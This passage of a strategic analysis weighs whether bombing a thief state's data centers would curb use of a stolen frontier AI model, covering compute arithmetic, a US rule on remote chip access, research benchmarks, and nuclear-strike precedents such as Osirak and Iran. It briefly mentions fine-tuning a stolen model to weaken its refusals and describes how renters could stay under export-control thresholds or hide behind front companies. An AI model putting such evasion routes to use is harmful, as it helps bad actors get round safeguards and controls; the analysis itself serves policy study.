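The 37-day figure applies only to a thief that had no compute to spare before the strike. A great power might lose less time, because its fleet could be much larger than one project needs. With 256 gigabytes of working memory, an instance of the 2-terabyte model has room for about 25 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. Ten thousand agents sharing instances this way would need 400 instances, or 6,400 accelerators. If each agent needed its own instance for speed, they would need 160,000 accelerators. A thief with 100,000 accelerators left could repeat the run in the original 88 hours if the agents shared instances, or in about six days if each had its own.

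Losing chips most limits the uses that can absorb any number of them. A security service that wanted the model to read everything a population writes could have it read only a tenth as much. A company selling access to the model would have to turn away most of its customers. Automated AI research is also in this group, but its losses may compound, because slower research this year means a weaker model next year.

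By Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch calls the smaller companies' shortage a huge handicap and doubts that clever engineering can fully make up for it. The shortage kept Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) behind the leaders, but the company still released GLM-5 a few weeks into 2026.

A strike on this scale reduces large-scale use of the stolen model but does not end it. The value of that use also falls by a smaller proportion than the number of chips, because a government left with enough compute for one project in ten will presumably keep the one it values most.

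### Computers the strike did not reach

So far the thief has had only what was left of its own AI fleet, but it could also look for compute elsewhere.

Many accelerators belong to civilian organizations such as universities, banks, hospitals and internet companies. A government could rent time on these machines or take them over. Because instances of the model work independently, it could spread them across many owners and use only a few servers from each. The country would lose whatever work those machines were doing before. A government could easily find 16 accelerators this way, but it would struggle to assemble 100,000.

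Smuggling offers more chips, since Lohn puts the value of illegal imports in the billions of dollars. If a smuggled accelerator costs $40,000, a billion dollars buys 25,000, enough to run about 1,560 instances of the 2-terabyte model. A thief that had spread such chips among several companies before a strike would keep some of them. Smuggling in replacements after the strike would be slower, especially if the victim and its allies were watching for large orders.

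China also makes its own accelerators. A weights file isn't tied to Nvidia's chips, although engineers would have to adapt the software that runs it. A stolen model that is good at programming could do part of that work. Lohn reported that, as of April, China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. This was apparently because the government wanted to build up a domestic market, even if that meant shortages in the near term. That policy leaves China with fewer chips to lose today, but it makes the country less dependent on foreign sellers if it has to rebuild. Epoch thinks the overall compute gap with the United States is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because domestic production is hard to expand quickly. It is less sure about what happens after that.

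The thief could also rent computers abroad. A foreign data center may be ready to use within hours, and the victim can't strike it without attacking a country that had no part in the theft. But the thief would have to load the stolen weights onto someone else's machines, where the operator may notice them or even copy them. The victim can also ask the operator or its government to close the account, a peaceful remedy of the kind it lost when the thief took the weights.

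### The American rule on remote access

The United States has tried to limit this kind of renting, though stolen models were not the main reason. Since 2023 it has required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country. Quartz (2026) reported in May that officials had reminded exporters of this rule in guidance. The rule covered who received the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that belonged to someone else.

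*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is meant to close the gap. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. Those are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

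How much the rule can do about a stolen model depends on how it defines "significant". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s at one data center, or across several that are linked and run as a single system.

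A thief trying to replace hundreds of thousands of lost accelerators would run into this rule almost at once. It also applies when a data center that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones. Operators that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule adds a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. These measures should make it much harder to rebuild a large fleet abroad after a strike.

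The threshold does very little to stop small-scale use. One instance needs 16 accelerators, about 2% of the threshold. A thief could rent 752 accelerators at one data center and run 47 instances without reaching the threshold, or run 470 by renting that many at each of ten unconnected data centers.

A state willing to steal a frontier model would probably also be willing to hide its identity when renting computers. The rule requires sellers and data centers to look into their customers' indirect owners, which will catch careless front companies, but intelligence services have long experience in setting up careful ones. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company may therefore be lawfully using many foreign accelerators that could also run a language model. Using them for that would break the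 rule, but a government whose data centers had just been bombed might do it anyway.

The penalties for breaking the rule may make it hard for an operator to buy more American chips, but the chips it already has will keep working. The bureau has been cautious about installed chips before. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the May guidance let "bona fide" data center operators keep using theirs until further notice, without defining the term. If the thief needs a foreign data center for only a few months, the operator's loss of next year's delivery may come too late to stop the thief.

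### Three kinds of thief

The same strike would affect a great power, a small state and a criminal group very differently. The table uses invented starting figures and the 2-terabyte model.

| Thief | Accelerators before | After losing 90% | Instances left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| Small state | 2,000 | 200 | 12 |
| Criminal group | 16, all rented | not applicable | 1 |

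The criminal group rents its accelerators under a false name or breaks into somebody else's account, so it has no data center of its own to strike. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, 16 would cost about $35,000 a month, which a successful extortion gang could afford. Bombing the data center it uses would mostly hurt the owner and the other customers, and the group could start again elsewhere as soon as it had uploaded the weights. The remote-access rule wouldn't help either, because 16 chips are far below the threshold. The group's main weakness is that it depends on companies that can close its account and on countries whose police can arrest it. It may also lack engineers who can run a frontier model well.

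Most people who discuss retaliation assume the thief is a great power. Such a thief could continue its hacking campaigns even if its largest data centers were destroyed. It would lose much of its large-scale work, for a period that depends on how quickly it could buy or make new chips. A victim therefore has more reason to consider a strike if it fears large-scale research using the stolen model than if it fears a few very good hackers.

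A strike can be most effective against a small state. A state with 2,000 accelerators could run 125 instances of the model, and losing nine-tenths of its accelerators would leave it with 12 instances. That would be too few for any plan that needed a hundred, but plenty for hacking. If all the accelerators were in one building, a single strike could destroy them all and deny the capability completely. But the state would need only 16 accelerators to run one instance again. It might rent them from a data center abroad, or buy two servers and drive them across the border.

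## Building on the stolen model after compute is lost

A thief with a few servers left can still run the stolen model, but the model will not improve by itself, and the victim keeps training new ones. To keep up, the thief has to improve the model, and most ways of doing that take far more compute than running it.

### Four ways to extend a model

The way to build on a stolen model that needs the least compute is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of what the operators want. A thief might use it to weaken the model's refusals or adapt the model to the thief's own language and software. Engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model. If the job takes 16 accelerators three days, almost no strike could prevent it.

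Reinforcement learning takes much more compute. The model attempts many tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts uses most of the compute. This is ordinary inference, so a thief can spread the work over whatever machines it has. Suppose a worthwhile run takes 5,000 accelerators two months, or 300,000 accelerator-days. A great power with 100,000 accelerators left could still do this, but a small state with 200 left would need about four years.

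Training a successor from scratch takes more compute than any other single job. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. A run that keeps 100,000 accelerators busy for 90 days uses 9 million accelerator-days. Epoch AI reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments to decide what goes into the final run. If the experiments need three times as much compute as the run itself, the whole project needs 36 million accelerator-days. That would take a million accelerators 36 days, or 100,000 accelerators about a year.

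The thief could also use instances of the stolen model as AI researchers to design experiments, write the code and decide what to try next. This takes compute both to run the researchers and to run their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, counts only the compute that runs the researchers, and warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold up progress.

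Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A thief that started with that much compute and lost 90% of it could still run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies now employ. But it would have too few chips for those AI researchers' experiments.

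### What the weights leave out

A weights file contains the result of training, but not how the developer produced it. It leaves out the training data, what the developer discarded from that data, and the practice tasks it built for reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the training recipe (the settings and stages of the run) and the engineers' know-how, much of which is knowing which experiments failed.

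Selecting training data can involve many decisions that a model's weights do not reveal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems' research judgement, describes a sample task of choosing 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool consists of raw web pages in nine languages, with 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and is full of spam, cookie notices and bad machine translation. Somebody who stole the finished model could measure how well it handled Zulu, but could not tell from the weights which pages the developer had kept or how often it had repeated them.

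Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief might be able to extract secrets by asking the model. A commenter objected that current frontier models do not reveal the insights used to train them, and that those insights are probably not in the training data. This seems right for most models sold to the public, but less certain for an internal model that a company has adapted to its own code and research notes.

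Banerjee also gives the obvious reply that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. Training code and experiment logs take up far less space than the weights, and a spy inside the network would probably take them. Know-how is harder to steal, although a state could try to hire the people who have it.

The thief has to rediscover by experiment whatever it failed to take, and experiments need compute. A strike on its compute therefore hurts a thief that took only the weights more than one that also took the training recipe.

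Competent rivals can rebuild a method from very little information. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A thief with the weights should be even faster. But it would then need chips for its own training run, and smaller labs still need compute for experiments even when they copy others' methods. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

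Whoever holds the stolen model can also train other models on its output, a method called distillation. Epoch estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of output, and guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. Assuming 5,000 tokens a second, a single instance of the stolen model would generate that many tokens in a little over nine days.

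Distillation mostly helps a lab catch up with the teacher model. To get a clearly better model, the thief would still need to use reinforcement learning or train a successor.

### A simulation of strikes without a theft

The most detailed attempt to quantify a strike's effect is a 2026 simulation that does not involve theft. It estimates how much longer the United States or China would take to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if a strike destroyed much of that country's compute.

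The simulation sets a target in effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method gets the same performance from half the calculations, the same chips count as twice as much compute. The author then projected how many chips each country would have, using a forecast of worldwide growth and Epoch's data on large clusters. In this projection, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the date of the strike, because the author expected tighter controls on imports, smuggling and rented machines. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how fast algorithms improve with a given amount of compute. To simulate a strike, the author removed compute on a chosen date and measured how much later the country reached the target.

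Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute once, with no further action, made very little difference because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute and plans to have 3 units in a year and 9 in two years, and a strike leaves it with 0.1. If the new chips still arrive on schedule, it is back to 1 unit in less than six months. It has 2.1 units after a year and 8.1 after two, which are 70% and 90% of what it had planned.

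Attacks on chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long as attacks on data centers did, since most of the compute that a fast-growing country will use has not been made yet. But they worked best when superintelligence was still far off, because by the time anyone had seen a very alarming model, most of the chips needed for further progress were already installed. Attacking chip production and data centers together did not raise the peak delay much, but it kept strikes effective until later in development.

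Destroying compute repeatedly had a much larger effect than destroying it once. In the repeated scenario, the attacker destroyed 90% of the existing compute and then 90% of whatever came online each month. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, losses slow it more as the total approaches zero. However, the attacker would have to keep bombing another country for years.

The defender could also pool its surviving compute. The author assumed that a government would give nine-tenths of this compute, and of all later additions, to the leading company, which would stop serving customers and use everything for research. Suppose that before the strike this company had 20% of the country's compute and spent 60% of it on research, or 12% of the national total. After a 90% loss, nine-tenths of the remainder is 9% of the original total, so the country's main research project has lost only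 a quarter of its compute. In the simulation, pooling nearly cancelled the effect of the combined attack on data centers and chip production. When the attacker hit only chip production, the leading company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

The author summarized the delay to superintelligence as roughly one to five years. In scenarios where the attack came in the last year of its development, the delay was never more than three years, because by then algorithms were improving too quickly for the shortage of chips to matter for long.

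These results depend heavily on the assumption that the country keeps building at its planned pace. The author acknowledged that investors and insurers may not want to pay for new data centers after someone has shown a willingness to bomb them, although a government could pay instead. The assumption is also more plausible for the United States than for China, which would have to replace its chips despite export controls. The three-year limit follows from a forecast that AI will greatly speed up AI research. If that forecast is wrong, better algorithms will make up for lost chips more slowly, and a strike will delay the country for longer.

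*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth about one to two years. By that rule of thumb, a country that lost 90% of its compute and never replaced it would fall about one to two years behind. That is near the bottom of the simulation's range, but it is weak evidence about a war because the rule compares two countries in peacetime.

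### How a stolen model ages

The simulation measures how long a country takes to reach a given level of capability. A country that steals a model has already reached that model's level, so the simulated delay from losing compute applies only to whatever it would have built next.

In this invented example, a thief steals the victim's tenth-generation model. The victim finishes a new generation every 6 months. The thief would also need 6 months to build a successor, but a strike on its compute raises that to 18. After that successor, the thief returns to 6 months per generation.

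| Months after the theft | Victim's best model | Thief's best, no strike | Thief's best after a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 18 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| 24 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

The strike never takes the thief below generation 10, but from the twelfth month onwards it leaves the thief two generations behind the victim instead of level. The third column may overstate the thief's progress, because a country that had to steal generation 10 may not be able to build generation 11 as fast as the victim. A slower thief would fall behind even without the strike, and the strike would delay it by another year.

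In month 12 the stolen model can do everything it could do on the day of the theft. How useful that is depends on whether the thief is using it against somebody. If it helps engineers design a better jet engine, the engine will work just as well after the victim has moved on to generation 12. But if the thief uses it to break into networks, it will succeed less often, because the victim's defenders can use generation 12 to find and fix the holes that generation 10 would have exploited.

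A stolen model also loses value as free models catch up. In hacking, that would take about seven months if the lag in the AI Security Institute's tests held. Banerjee similarly doubts that another state would pay much for stolen weights if open models are only a couple of months behind.

A strike soon after the theft therefore matters more than one a year later. By then, much of the advantage from the theft has faded anyway, and the strike mainly delays the thief's next model.

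The thief could also steal another model instead of building a successor. If it stole generation 12 in month 12, it would catch up that day, and the strike would have gained the victim only the year already past. Banerjee suspects a thief may have only one chance, because the labs would tighten their security after a theft, but would not be surprised if it had many. A victim that bombed the thief's data centers without fixing its own security would take a great risk for little gain.

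### When a delay loses the race

So far the strike has only slowed the thief down. The best argument that it could do more starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a lead great enough to allow "complete world domination". They describe and criticise the view that whoever first controls AI as capable as people in every field will have such a lead, because large groups of these systems could greatly speed up technological and then military progress.

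On this view, a thief steals a frontier model to automate research on a huge scale and build more advanced AI before its rivals do. A few instances are not enough for that. The thief needs compute to run the automated researchers, test their ideas and train the models they design. If a strike destroys that compute, the thief may still be able to continue its hacking campaign, but it will permanently lose the race to advanced AI.

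The argument is stronger if AI research reinforces itself. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better and more efficient systems, so the same chips can support a larger research workforce. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles.

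Suppose r is 1.5. A doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes about 1.6 times as much work because the easy discoveries have already been made. Twice as many researchers finish that work in about four-fifths of the time, so each doubling is quicker than the last. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace, and below 1 they get slower.

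Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though these estimates are very uncertain. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

At a tenfold pace, a one-year lag would equal ten years of progress at today's rate. A thief that had lost 90% of its compute could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If its first doubling would have taken four months before the strike, it might take 40 months afterwards, while the victim reached the tenfold pace in 18 months. The thief's own loop would still start eventually, but far too late to catch up.

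Chip replacement weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. The 40-month estimate is based on the thief never getting another chip. If new chips came as quickly as in the example of the fast-growing country above, the thief would regain its old level of compute in five or six months. Pooling compute would also help, and a government with a secret stolen model would probably want to keep it in one organisation anyway. But five months is a long time in an 18-month sprint. Near the end of the sprint, when the victim was moving at ten times today's pace, it would make about as much progress in five months as it would in four years at today's pace.

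The victim also benefits from better algorithms, which limits how much they help the thief catch up. Epoch observes that ideas spread both ways between labs with a lot of compute and labs with little, and that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. If the thief and the victim both become twice as efficient, the victim is still as far ahead as before. Algorithmic progress still helps the thief reach a fixed target, such as a model that can design a particular weapon.

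### Whether researchers can replace experiments

How much a chip shortage would slow automated research depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means one input can easily replace the other, while a σ close to zero means extra thinking does little without more experiments, just as hiring more drivers doesn't help a company that has run out of lorries.

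Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from data on AI labs and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, σ was about zero, meaning that one could hardly replace the other. They attributed much of the difficulty to poor data on research compute and wages.

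If a thief's researchers are AI systems, a strike on its compute reduces both research labour and experiments, since both use the same kind of chip. Suppose each falls from 100 to 10. Research output also falls from 100 to 10, whether or not labour and experiments can substitute for each other, but substitution affects how well the thief can recover. Suppose it distils the stolen model into a smaller one that does the same research work with a quarter of the compute, which raises labour to 40. If labour and experiments are perfect substitutes with equal weight, research output rises to their average, 25. If the thief needs both in fixed proportion, output stays at 10, and only more chips will raise it.

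Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, in which case every advance would need frontier-scale tests. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and may get better at it. A strike would come much closer to preventing automated research if large experiments prove necessary.

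### How far good judgement saves compute

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, is the best evidence so far on whether a strong model could use a small number of chips more efficiently. To test research judgement separately from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn have the model under test propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia accelerator.

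Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budgets and the same AI programmer, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much compute people and models needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs ÷ compute the model needs

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of the 20 models with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best experts. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks.

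Suppose a thief that had relied on excellent human researchers steals a model with a multiplier of 2.3 and loses 90% of its own compute. Its experiments would then be worth 0.1 × 2.3, or 23% of what they had been, compared with 10% without the stolen model.

Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would take a little over six months to go from 2.3 to 10, enough to cancel a tenfold loss of compute. But the doubling comes from new models, and the thief's copy does not change. If the trend continued for a year after the theft, the victim's newest model would use experimental compute 16 times as efficiently as the stolen one. Jaffe and Sherburn also measure the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used. That has doubled only about every 14.6 months, so after a year the victim's model would be about 1.8 times as good as the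 stolen one by that measure.

A thief could get a little more out of the copy it has. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the cost rose by 53%, though the gain may have been chance. This is weak evidence that thinking can replace some experiments. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, and a thief can skip an experiment if the model predicts its result accurately.

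These results are hard to apply to a strike. The multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that this is not the same as needing less hardware. A strike would leave each surviving chip as fast as before but reduce the number of experiments that could run in parallel. For research as small as the *TasteVal* tasks, that loss would matter little to a great power. With 100,000 accelerators left, it could run 100,000 of these experiments at once. The loss would matter more for experiments that each needed tens of thousands of chips, but *TasteVal* has no such tasks.

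The tasks are also tidier than real research because every attempt gets a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. In a sample of 540 submissions from the models, every component already existed in the literature. The human experts invented nothing in these tests either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

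*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' research proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to those in the published work, but their concrete approaches matched it much less well. Matching later publications is an odd test of good ideas, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly. Still, the result suggests that a thief would need its human scientists to steer the work, and a strike on data centers would leave most of them alive.

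When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. If it were right, even the shorter delays in the strike simulation would use up much of the time left in the race.

### Whether the race has a finish line

The case for denial depends on the victim's lead becoming permanent at some point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow the winner to dominate the losers completely. If it would not, they argue, losing is much less frightening because the losers may eventually catch up. In that case, a strike that made the thief lose the race would only delay the thief.

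Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, and compares AI with nuclear weapons, on which the American monopoly lasted only four years. It also questions whether a shortage of compute keeps a rival behind, reporting that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls.

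Epoch, by contrast, thinks that the gap in ability has stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute has too, and that both could widen as American companies finish data centers with millions of chips. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap may be growing. We can infer little from either account about a sudden loss of 90% of compute, which is far more drastic than export controls.

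Even an explosion in AI research might not settle the race quickly. Chan and colleagues think it could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also allow that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because physical experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. In that case, a thief a year behind in software might be only slightly behind in the weapons it could build.

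## What strikes on nuclear programmes show about delay

No state appears to have bombed data centers over a stolen AI model, so estimates of the delay this would cause rest on simulations and assumptions. But states have bombed nuclear facilities, and scholars have debated for decades what the attackers gained. The comparison is imperfect because uranium can't be copied like a file, but these cases are the best evidence on how a country behaves after losing machines it relied on.

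### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France in 1976. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a state can use to make a bomb. Iraq said the reactor was for science, but Israel said it supported a secret weapons programme and had to be destroyed before it started up, because hitting a working reactor might cause a meltdown. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* rates the raid a success by Israel's own narrow standard, but arguably a strategic failure for Israel's long-term security.

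Several facts support the view that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq lost the reactor, France refused to help its nuclear programme any further, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has argued that neither Iraq nor Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007, ever fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes this argument and rejects it.

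The rejection relies on Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which used Iraqi sources that became available only after the American invasion of 2003. It found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Until then Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to the summary in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq wanted it for practice, in case the country later acquired a better one that inspectors did not monitor.

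After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to building a bomb. Its size surprised the UN inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War.

Both sides accept that Iraq lost one route to a bomb and had to take a harder one. They disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence on the state of the programme in 1981. But no document can show what Saddam Hussein would have decided later in the 1980s, with a working reactor and in the middle of a long war with Iran.

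Iraq's programme finally ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, and had to let in inspectors, who took the programme apart. Israel could not have planned on any of this, and if Saddam had not invaded, the delay might have ended with an Iraqi bomb. A ten-year delay has some value because a lot can happen in ten years, but that is a much weaker argument for a six-month delay.

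### Sixteen attacks

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) describe how they compiled a list of every known attack on nuclear facilities since 1941, along with attacks that governments seriously considered but decided against. They examined whether each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb.

Peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, the United States and its allies had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants because they did not know about all of them.

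The peacetime result rests on only two cases, Israel's raids on Osirak and Syria, which are too few to establish much. If Braut-Hegghammer's account is right, Osirak may not have been a success. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the record probably makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a typical target.

The raids on Iraq and Syria had some effect because each country had concentrated its work in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, who sometimes backed away after a strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that Iran, by contrast, had spread out its facilities, needed less foreign help and had the engineers to rebuild. They also found that strikes caused the most delay when they came long before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify.

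Braut-Hegghammer suggested in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that a bomb is not worth the trouble, while one that can already produce bomb material may speed up, because it has the skills to rebuild and a stronger reason to want a deterrent. For states in between, the effect could go either way. There are too few cases to test this hypothesis.

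A state that steals a frontier model skips the years of work during which a strike would be most effective. Even a strike the following week would therefore fall at the late end of this range.

Attackers had to strike more than once even in the earliest case, where the target was an almost ideal bottleneck. During the Second World War, a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway was Germany's only source of heavy water, which its reactor design required. A British glider raid failed in November 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs stopped production for some months, but the Germans gave up making heavy water there only after American bombers hit the plant that November.

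### Iran's machines and Iran's uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the campaign ended 12 days later. The main targets were enrichment plants, where fast-spinning centrifuges raise uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three plants that outsiders knew to be operating. UN News (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant.

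The uranium Iran had already enriched seems to have fared much better. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%; weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Most of the stock is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms might lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz.

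The 440.9-kilogram figure for Iran's uranium stockpile is an estimate for the day the bombing began, and as of its September 2026 report the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

The surviving uranium matters because Iran has already done nearly all the work of enriching it. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units (the measure of enrichment effort) if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60% and leaving waste at 20%, it takes about 2.2 units, or about 1% as much. Each kilogram at 90% would use up 1.75 kilograms of the stock, so 440.9 kilograms would yield about 252, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each.

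### How much delay the bombing caused

President Trump said the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with low confidence that they had set it back by only months. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of the disagreement between American and Israeli estimates to different assumptions about how Iran would rebuild. Israeli analysts expected Iran to abandon the bombed sites for new ones, while the Americans seemed to expect it to repair them.

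CSIS also sketched two scenarios for how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In both, Iran has thousands of spare centrifuges that inspectors never counted. If Iran can still reach its stock of enriched uranium, it needs about six weeks to install nine cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) and another 5 to 10 days to enrich enough for one bomb. Allowing for uncertainty, CSIS gives a range of one to three months. If the stock is destroyed or out of reach, Iran has to start from barely enriched uranium with 15 to 20 cascades, which takes at least 6 to 12 months.

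Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a complete nuclear weapon, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year. By these estimates, the strikes added about six months.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and by early May it had not changed the American estimate. The United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets, although Israel had hit several nuclear facilities. Some analysts also thought there were few major nuclear targets left that bombs could destroy easily and safely. Iran counts 17 waves of strikes on its nuclear sites over the two years, according to *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* in the state newspaper Iran Daily. The later waves evidently achieved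 much less than the first few.

An estimate of nine months to a year is how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so it does not shrink simply because time passes. Iran denies wanting a bomb. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This is weak evidence against Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 warning that an attack could speed up Iran's nuclear programme, because a government that expected more bombing would probably rebuild elsewhere.

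Iran may have another place to enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported alarm over another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which CSIS describes as even better fortified than Fordow.

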